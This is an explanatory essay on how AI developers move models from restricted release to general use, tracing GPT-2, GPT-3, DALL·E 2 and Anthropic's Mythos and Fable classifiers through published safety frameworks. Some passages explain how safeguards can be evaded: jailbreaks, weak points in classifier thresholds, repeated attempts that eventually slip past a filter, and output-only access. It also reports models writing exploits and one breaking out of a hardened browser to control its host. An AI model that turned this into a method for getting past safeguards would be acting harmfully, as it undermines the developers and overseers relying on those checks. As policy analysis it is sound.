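# Moving AI systems from restricted release to general use: criteria, decisions, review and reversal

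## What restricted release means and how it began

Restricted release means giving an AI system to a limited set of approved people or organisations instead of to the public. A developer may intend the restriction as a first stage or keep it permanently. The practice took hold among makers of generative AI after OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved some of their models' strongest cybersecurity capabilities for vetted defenders.

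In a *restricted tier*, only approved people or organisations may use a system, or use it with fewer safeguards. Under *Project Glasswing*, for example, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of launch partners and just over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *General use*, or general availability, means release to anyone who accepts the ordinary terms and pays the ordinary price, with no individual vetting. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026. *Promotion* means moving a model, a capability or a user from a more restricted tier to a less restricted one, as when OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in 2021. *Demotion* is the reverse.

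*Safeguards* are measures in or around a model that limit misuse, such as a developer's monitoring of customer accounts and its power to close them. A *classifier* is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it identifies as dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, catch requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past safeguards, such as presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. *Trusted access* is a programme that gives vetted users capabilities that the public cannot have. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a pilot in which access to the enhanced cybersecurity capabilities of a model called GPT-5.3-Codex depends on a user's identity and trustworthiness.

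### Four reasons to restrict a release

The best-known reason for restricting release is that someone could misuse a system that works well to do harm. A separate reason is unreliability, which may harm even well-meaning users. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose developers at Microsoft found its answers often biased or offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

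Developers also restrict access because they lack computing capacity. On the day Anthropic declared Fable 5 safe for general use, it announced that the model would leave its subscription plans after two weeks and return as a standard part of them when capacity allowed. Some restrictions also protect a commercial advantage. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists competition, intellectual property and misuse among the reasons for withholding the parts of a system that would let others replicate it.

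What would justify ending a restriction depends on why it was imposed. If the aim was to prevent misuse, the developer has to show that a malicious user would gain little from the model, either because the safeguards hold or because the same help is easy to get elsewhere. If the concern was unreliability, the developer needs ordinary performance evidence, such as how often the system gives an honest user a false or offensive answer, which jailbreak testing doesn't provide. A restriction caused by a chip shortage can end when more chips arrive. A commercial restriction ends when wider sale becomes more profitable, regardless of the safety evidence.

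Confusing these reasons is harmful. If a developer cites safety when it is short of chips, outsiders will mistake the delay for caution and expect the same caution next time. Worse, a developer can lift a restriction meant to prevent misuse because capacity became available or a competitor launched, without having learned anything about misuse. In several early cases, it is hard to tell which reason explains the restriction.

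### GPT-2: four steps in nine months

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file of these numbers, called the model's *weights*, can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (124 million in its later documents). It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded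 that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It hoped to gain time for discussion.

In May 2019 OpenAI took the second step, releasing a version with 345 million parameters (a figure later given as 355 million). It now called the procedure *staged release*, meaning the gradual release of a family of models so that people can study the effects of each before the next arrives. It also gave the two larger versions to selected partners in AI and security. OpenAI had considered, among other factors, how easily various users could produce coherent text with each size, how soon others would replicate the model, evidence of actual use, and demand for beneficial purposes. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the smallest model but substantially lower than for the largest, and thought that many others could already train something similar.

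In August 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, along with findings that it said made it more cautious. In research at Cornell University, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate to work, while the available detectors reached the low to mid-90s. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Four research institutions were studying the models, and OpenAI said that their findings, or malicious use of the new version, could still change its plan to release the largest version.

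OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI gave several reasons. Readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already released. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it expected publication to help researchers working on detection. Others had released larger models since August, and OpenAI wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

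OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 model may well have been right, but it is hard to tell what rule it followed. Its new detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, well short of the level OpenAI had named in August. One of its partners, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. Neither finding stopped the release, because OpenAI had published factors to weigh but had not set levels that had to be met before release.

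The credibility comparison is also flawed because it measured the new model against the last one released. A developer that always does this can release much more credible models over time through a series of small increases. The previous increase had been larger, from 6.07 to 6.72. As for the lack of visible misuse, OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats, and it could not see what people did with copies on their own machines. Still, when OpenAI (2024) looked back on the episode for the US government, it attributed its confidence to the absence of significant misuse.

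### From publishing files to controlling access

OpenAI changed its method in June 2020 with GPT-3, a much more capable successor. It kept the weights on its own servers and let approved customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open publication: sales would fund its research; the models were so expensive to run that few others could have used the files; and an API let the company respond to misuse and broaden access over time, whereas it could never adjust access to a published model. Only the third reason is about danger, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have been enough on its own.

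OpenAI also restricted use of the API itself, opening it as a private beta because, it said, it could not foresee all the consequences. It reviewed every proposed application before launch, considering how open-ended and risky the application was and who would use it. In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. By then, it had received tens of thousands of requests for access to the API.

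Shevlane named this arrangement *structured access*, meaning a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system. It requires both use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop the user from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. Because a model is both information and a tool, a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. The developer can then watch how people use the model, change the rules, and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. GPT-2's release does not meet this definition. Holding back the larger sizes was a crude control, since the smaller models were also worse at harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it.

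The obvious objection to structured access is that it puts the developer, which has a commercial interest, in charge. Shevlane replies that open publication does not share out that power either, because it leaves each user free to do as they like and gives none of them a say in common rules. The remedy would be for governments or independent bodies to set standards for access. That seems right, but such institutions did not exist when OpenAI opened GPT-3.

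OpenAI ended the GPT-3 waiting list on 18 November 2021, letting developers in supported countries sign up and start at once. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with safeguards: models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, review of applications before launch, and monitoring for misuse. The announcement did not give the filter's error rate or state how good the filter had to be. Adult content remained banned because OpenAI's system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable use, and the company said it meant to relax such bans as the filters improved. This is a promotion criterion of a sort, though an outsider could not have checked whether OpenAI had met it.

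DALL·E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions, went through the same process in under six months. OpenAI first showed it to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in April 2022, then admitted about 1,000 people a week. In July, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the company began inviting a million people from the waiting list. It ended the waiting list in September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company did so because it had learned from real-world use how to improve its safety systems, its filters were better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, and it had new ways to detect and stop misuse.

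A company can vet 200 people, but it is hard to see how it could vet a million in a few weeks, so from July onwards the list probably did little except control the speed of growth. Competition may also have contributed to the decision to end the list. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that the image generator Midjourney had been in open beta since mid-July and that Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither. Given the timing, the decision cannot be credited to safety improvements alone, though this does not prove that rivals forced it.

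### Degrees of openness

By 2022, "released" could describe very different arrangements. Solaiman, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, sorted them into a gradient of six levels: fully closed; gradual or staged release; hosted access, where users type into the developer's own interface; access through a cloud service or API; downloadable; and fully open, including training data and all other components. Hosted, API and downloadable systems can each be public or gated (open only to selected people). More open systems can be studied more thoroughly by outside researchers and leave power less concentrated, but the developer has less control over risks.

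Of the six categories on this scale, only staged release describes a movement between levels. Developers can lose control of that movement. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman notes that gating also does not work well for downloadable files, because an approved user can pass them on. Developers therefore need to keep the weights secure if they hope to lift a restriction in an orderly way, or to reimpose it if things go wrong.

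*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) later refined the idea of release by distinguishing between making a system *available* and making it *accessible*. Whether people can use an available system depends on resources (computing power and price), technical usability (whether there is a simple interface) and utility (whether, say, it handles their language). Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 405B model for anyone to download, yet running it locally took at least eight specialised processors costing some $200,000. ChatGPT's weights are closed, but anybody can use it through a text box. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on the plan with ChatGPT. A formal move to general use may therefore change little if the price keeps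 most people out, while a better interface or a price cut can widen a system's reach without a formal decision.

For GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL·E 2, OpenAI itself chose what to consider, judged the evidence and announced the result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) instead proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) called on AI companies to publish their criteria for widening access, for rolling it back and for not releasing a model at all.

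What must a developer show before it opens a restricted system to everyone, and how strong must the evidence be? Who decides whether the evidence is good enough, when the developer both knows the system best and profits from selling it? Once a restriction is in place, does anyone review it, and when? Can a developer restore a restriction after lifting it? OpenAI, for example, kept its ban on adult content when it opened GPT-3, and promised to revisit the ban as its filters improved, but set no date.

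## What moves to general use: a model, a capability or a user

A developer can widen access in three ways. It can open the same system to everyone, as OpenAI did when it dropped the waiting list for GPT-3. It can open only some of a system's capabilities, by releasing a version with extra safeguards that block the others. Or it can admit more users to a tier that stays closed to the public, as Anthropic did in early June 2026 when it expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

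The evidence a developer needs depends on what it is moving to general use. Before opening the same system to everyone, it has to know what the worst person likely to sign up could do with it. Before releasing a safeguarded version, it has to know whether the safeguards work, because the underlying capability hasn't changed. Before admitting a user, it has to know what they want the system for and whether they can keep their account secure. Evidence for one of these decisions doesn't necessarily support another, so a developer can't conclude from one customer's careful use that the public would be careful too.

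*Output-only access* is an intermediate form in which users receive the model's output, such as a patch for a flaw in their software, but cannot send the model requests.

### Was Mythos promoted?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make that model generally available, but eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". It said it would first need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try new ones on an upcoming Claude Opus model, which posed less risk. It did not set a date or specify how well the safeguards had to perform.

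Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Many people took this to mean that Mythos had gone public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had made wider access depend on building sufficient safeguards, and Anthropic now said it had built them. Anthropic also said that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

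Results for later versions support this reading. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Cybersecurity360's *Claude Fable 5.1 e Mythos 5.1* reported that Anthropic attributed the gap mainly to tasks on which Fable's cyber safeguards intervened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the November versions scored 74.6 and 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research tasks. A company that wanted to use Mythos in April to rewrite old code could buy practically the same help in June.

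But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, not because it was good at rewriting old code. Anthropic intended Fable 5 to give the public none of this hacking ability at launch. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview for general use, and in November 2026 it was still offering the latest Mythos only to vetted organisations.

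Press coverage confused the release of a model with the release of a capability. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) also described Mythos 5 as a restricted-access model. Chris Boehm, a technology chief at the security company Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that 200 organisations having the capability barely mattered to the industry, but that now everyone could use it on their own code. His second claim was wrong in June for finding security flaws, because Fable 5 sent such requests to Opus 4.8.

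Anthropic in effect promoted most of what Mythos could do but held back the hacking skills that had led it to restrict the model. Anyone with a subscription could now use most of the model, so calling it "not promoted" would be misleading, but simply calling it "promoted" would suggest that Anthropic had judged those skills safe for the public.

The pairing also creates a risk that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did not. Users could not make a small GPT-2 write like the largest version, because the small model lacked the ability. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so a user who gets past Fable's classifiers gets some of what Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. The safety of the public product therefore depends on the safeguards, so it is important to know exactly what they block.

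The number of people admitted to the closed tier did not rise steadily. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it limited the model to some organisations in the United States and said it hoped to widen access with the US government's cooperation (Mynavi News, *Anthropic「Fable 5.1」発表 長時間のAIエージェント処理を強化、キャッシュ料金75％減*, 2026). An organisation admitted to one version could therefore have to wait for the next. In October, Anthropic let security teams in general apply through an expanded verification programme.

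### The safety margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains which cybersecurity requests Anthropic blocks. Some requests are clearly harmful, such as asking the model to build a chain of software exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as asking it to find the flaws in a program, which either a defender or an attacker might do. The rest are benign. Anthropic's classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that Anthropic knows are probably benign, which it calls the *safety margin*.

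The margin helps the classifier catch harmful requests that look a little more innocent than usual. It also limits the damage from a jailbreak that shifts the classifier's output only slightly, because the model will then answer requests from the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It knew that this would block more harmless work, and accepted this so that it could release the rest of the model sooner.

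A developer can reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold for blocking, which lets through more benign requests but also risks letting through more harmful ones. It can also train the classifier to distinguish benign requests from harmful ones better, which need not let through more harmful ones. Users can't tell which the developer has done, since both result in fewer blocks. To find out, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests the classifier missed on the same test before and after the change.

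### How the boundary moved

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average includes programmers who never mention cells or viruses, so it is a poor guide to what a biology teacher experienced. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, is a better guide. It gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

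The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 in virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, and the test covered one coding tool at one moment. Still, the results suggest that the classifier was probably reacting to the topic of biology much more than to how dangerous a question was. That fits Anthropic's later statement that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

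The test's author also warned that Anthropic could retune the classifier on its own servers without changing the model. A developer can therefore move a capability into or out of general use without releasing anything, and outsiders may learn of it only if the developer announces it or they keep testing.

Anthropic first tightened its restrictions. It had suspended Fable 5 because of US export controls, and when it restored the model on 1 July, it added a classifier to block a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic said the classifier blocked that technique in over 99 percent of cases, but would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

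On 7 August, Anthropic opened a large part of biology to Fable 5's users. They could now ask the model to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

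To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use research can serve good or bad ends). Anthropic offered no other evidence that the classifier still caught harmful requests, which matters most for safety. It did not report the rate of missed harmful requests before or after the change, or how many harmful examples it had tried.

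This is a serious gap. Anthropic wrote that the classifier had become better at spotting subtle differences between benign and dual-use queries, and its diagram showed the line moving towards the harmful end. Both may be true, but the 85 percent figure is consistent with either a much better classifier or a laxer one, and readers have to take Anthropic's word for which it was. Anthropic may have had a good reason to keep details from attackers, though a single overall miss rate would probably not have helped them much.

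### Finding flaws, but not exploiting them

From the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, anyone could use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocked searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship their products, as well as penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) and the writing of exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argues that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, whereas attackers often have only the binary.

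This time Anthropic published more evidence. It explained that a simple detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, then passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic also tested for missed harmful requests and reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers had reached the test's ceiling. The classifiers blocked far less harmless defensive coding than Fable 5's had, though still more than Opus 5's. Mynavi News reported that cyber interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool fell by about 60 percent on average.

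A top score on a fixed set of harmful examples is better than no score, but it doesn't measure the miss rate in real use, where attackers invent new requests. For its separate test on the search for vulnerabilities, Anthropic drew requests from traffic that its monitoring detectors had picked out, then had a language model label them. The sample therefore excluded any disguised requests the detectors had overlooked.

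The system card contains a stronger argument for drawing the line between finding a flaw and exploiting it, although Anthropic did not put it this way. In one internal test, AI models looked for new flaws in open-source software and tried to turn them into exploits. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7 percent of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4 percent. Since the public could already use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, letting Fable 5.1 do the same probably gave attackers little they didn't already have.

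In exploitation, however, Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on 17 targets in the same test, and Opus 5 on 4. In another test, built on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98 percent of trials, against 52.4 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic kept its block on exploitation, where its new model was much better than the one it had already released.

Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5.1 gave no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks is too broad. Anthropic based it on the classifiers firing consistently across its cyber capability tests, but those tests involved writing exploits, which Fable 5.1 blocks. Fable 5.1 is supposed to answer the request itself when a user only wants to find flaws in source code.

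The argument from Opus 5 looked weaker by November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In a test on 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws in Firefox. If Fable 5.2 searches source code as freely as Fable 5.1 did, the public can now find flaws that the generally available Opus models would miss. That may still be worthwhile, since defenders benefit too, but it is a bigger step than the one in September.

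In Anthropic's early testing, the safeguards on Fable 5.2 blocked requests about 55 percent less often than those on its predecessor. The drop was larger in cybersecurity (about 60 percent) than in biology (about 40 percent). Penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research remained restricted. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before, but the drop in blocks does not show whether that is true.

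Almost all of these figures compare one version with the previous one, as OpenAI's credibility scores for GPT-2 did. A reader can't combine the percentages into a total, because one counts interventions per session in a coding tool and another counts blocks across several products. After the launch figure of under 5 percent of sessions, Anthropic mostly announced how much the blocks had fallen, not how many remained.

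### Giving users the output without the model

On 21 August, Anthropic also began letting companies on its Enterprise plan run Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less to exploit.

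An administrator switches the product on and a user picks a code repository. Mythos 5 scans it and returns each finding with a category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. Users who want to work on a fix interactively use the models their organisation already has, so the scan doesn't give them access to Mythos anywhere else. Anthropic also began working with security companies to use Mythos 5 within their products in the same way.

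Output-only access is more restrictive than the structured access that Shevlane described, because the customer gets neither the weights nor free use of the model. It reaches many more people than vetting can. Help Net Security reported that by November, Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security even if they were outside the cybersecurity verification programme.

The main weakness of output-only access is that users choose which code to submit. A report of a serious flaw can help an attacker as well as the software's owner. Anthropic says that Claude Security scans code the customer owns, but it did not explain how it checks ownership, and anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository. An attacker would still have to write the exploit without Mythos, which is a real obstacle. Anthropic said that it and its partners had measures to keep the model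 within its intended scope, but it published no test of them with the announcement. The case for output-only access therefore rests mostly on plausible reasoning rather than test results.

### Why better classifiers still lead to vetting

Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, yet Anthropic has kept building ways to vet users. Part of the reason is that when harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks are harmless.

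Take an invented example. Users send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the rest. (That 5 percent is a share of requests, and should not be confused with Anthropic's figure for sessions.)

- Harmful requests caught: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- Benign requests blocked: 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995, or about 50,000

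Only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful. If the developer cut false alarms by 85 percent without missing any more harmful requests, the classifier would still wrongly block 0.75 percent of benign requests, or about 7,500, while catching the same 99 harmful ones. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly block only about one benign request in 10,000.

The developer could instead accept more misses, but attackers can try again, so even a low miss rate can be dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account. Still, when one success could be catastrophic, it makes sense to catch as much as possible and tolerate many false alarms.

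*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, defends this choice by arguing that users were never going to get an unrestricted Mythos. Without the broad classifiers, they would have had Opus all the time instead of only in the few percent of cases that trigger a fallback. This argument is convincing for most users, but not for a virologist, whose professional questions go to Opus anyway.

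Better training can't remove all of the virologist's false alarms either. As Anthropic pointed out, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner and a pharmacologist could send identical requests. No classifier given only the request could tell them apart, because the difference lies in who they are and what they intend to do with the answer.

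Vetting users provides some of that missing information. Suppose the 50,000 blocked benign requests in the example came from 2,000 laboratories and security teams. The developer could check each applicant once, lift the relevant blocks for those it approves, and keep a strict classifier for everyone else. Vetting would produce fewer mistakes, but each could be worse, because an attacker who passes the check avoids those blocks on every later request rather than just one.

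To limit that damage, a developer can vet people for one capability at a time. In June, Anthropic planned its first biology programme this way. It would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers but leave the cyber safeguards in place. If a laboratory with a good reason to study viruses asked for help breaking into a server, its request would still go to Opus 4.8.

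## When safeguards count as good enough for general release

Vetted access can serve laboratories and security teams, but most people will use a model only if its developer releases it to everyone. Developers mostly base that decision on whether safeguards have reduced the risk from the model's dangerous capabilities enough. Anthropic applied this criterion in June 2026, when it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Fable 5. OpenAI applied it in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber capability.

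The criterion rests on three premises:

1. The developer has measured what the model can do, including what a skilled attacker could get out of it.
2. The safeguards hold against determined users.
3. The risk that remains is acceptable.

A developer can learn much about a model's abilities by testing it, but to find out whether the safeguards hold, it needs to have people attack them. No test can show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm people are willing to risk and for what benefit.

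### What developers have promised to show

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published policies on dangerous capabilities. Typically, the developer specifies which levels of capability would be dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises safeguards for any model that reaches them.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with *High* capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and one with *Critical* capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy either until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff first write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well they work, and the remaining risk. They can argue that malicious users won't get the capability out of the model,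 that monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. OpenAI lists gradual release to wider groups as one way to support the last argument, so a limited release is optional.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) said the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach. Under the new framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It must also write down why it accepts the risk and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This record is useful because it gives a later reviewer something definite to check.

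Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a rule that a corporate governance body must approve a safety case before a model with such a capability becomes generally available. As stated there, the rule does not specify what a smaller release must pass. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, judged that version an improvement but called its new governance section thin and said the company still relied on its own judgement.

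Anthropic used to have the most explicit deployment rule of the three. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that was far enough below its capability thresholds. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if it had put a specified set of stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need still stronger ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

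Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), consists mainly of recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's safety work, and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review some of them. A risk report is harder for an outsider to check than the old rule, because the outsider has to judge its argument instead of confirming that Anthropic had installed the listed safeguards. However, a good report may also reveal more than a checklist would.

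Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025. Meta's allows release only once a model's risk has been reduced to a "moderate" level, and until then limits access to a small research team. Microsoft's requires further review and protections for a model with high or critical risk. These protections can include phased release to trusted users.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter define in advance which risks they will accept, allow a safety margin, and put a model on the market only if it meets their criteria. The chapter also gives staged access as an example of a safeguard. A developer may open its API to vetted users first, widen access as it learns from monitoring, or hold back the weights at the start. The chapter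 comes closer than most of the company documents to treating restricted release as a stage on the way to general use, but it doesn't require developers who sign to use staged access.

| Document | What the developer must show before general release | Limited release as an intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Optional, as evidence that users can be trusted |
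| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk is acceptable, with a written justification | Not a set stage |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 update | A safety case that a corporate governance body approves | Implied, since the rule covers general availability |
| Anthropic, May 2025 policy | Capability well below the thresholds, or the required safeguards in place | Optional, for trusted users |
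| Meta, 2025 | Risk reduced to moderate | Research team only while risk is high |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Further review and protections for high or critical risk | Optional, through phased release |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Risks meet criteria that the developer set in advance | Optional, through staged access |

None of the rules in the table sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The figures in OpenAI's two documents define how large a harm must be to count, not how likely it may be before OpenAI must hold a model back. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Two developers could adopt the same wording even if one would accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in a hundred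 and the other would insist on one in a million.

### Access decisions without a procedure

Kembery and Reed (2024) argued in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that developers were deciding who should get what access in an ad hoc and opaque way, with little evidence. OpenAI's framework at the time, for example, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not explain what would make a party trustworthy.

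One proposal is for each developer to adopt a *Responsible Access Policy*. The developer would test what a model can do under each form of access, since someone who can retrain a model may get more out of it than someone who can only chat with it. It would assess the skills, resources and aims of each group of users. It would also commit in advance to conditions for when to "roll forward" a group's access or roll it back, and its report on each decision would include the circumstances that would change the decision.

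Developers have since adopted some of this. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework suggests ways to establish trust, such as identity checks and measures to stop banned users from opening new accounts. It also suggests testing these measures, for instance by counting how many accounts hired attackers can create before OpenAI notices. The written justification OpenAI introduced in 2026 resembles the report Kembery and Reed wanted.

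But OpenAI calls these measures illustrative and warns against treating them as a checklist. It has not published how many fake accounts it would accept. Anthropic's April 2026 condition for releasing Mythos-class models more widely was just as vague. Developers have more terms for describing access decisions than they had in 2024, but they still have few rules that would commit them to a particular decision.

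### Measuring the capability

OpenAI tries to measure what an attacker could eventually get a model to do, rather than what an ordinary user sees. It tests a version that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

This kind of testing is much better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that it is safe. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on this test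 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the host computer. After that, the exact score hardly mattered, and OpenAI classed the model as Critical.

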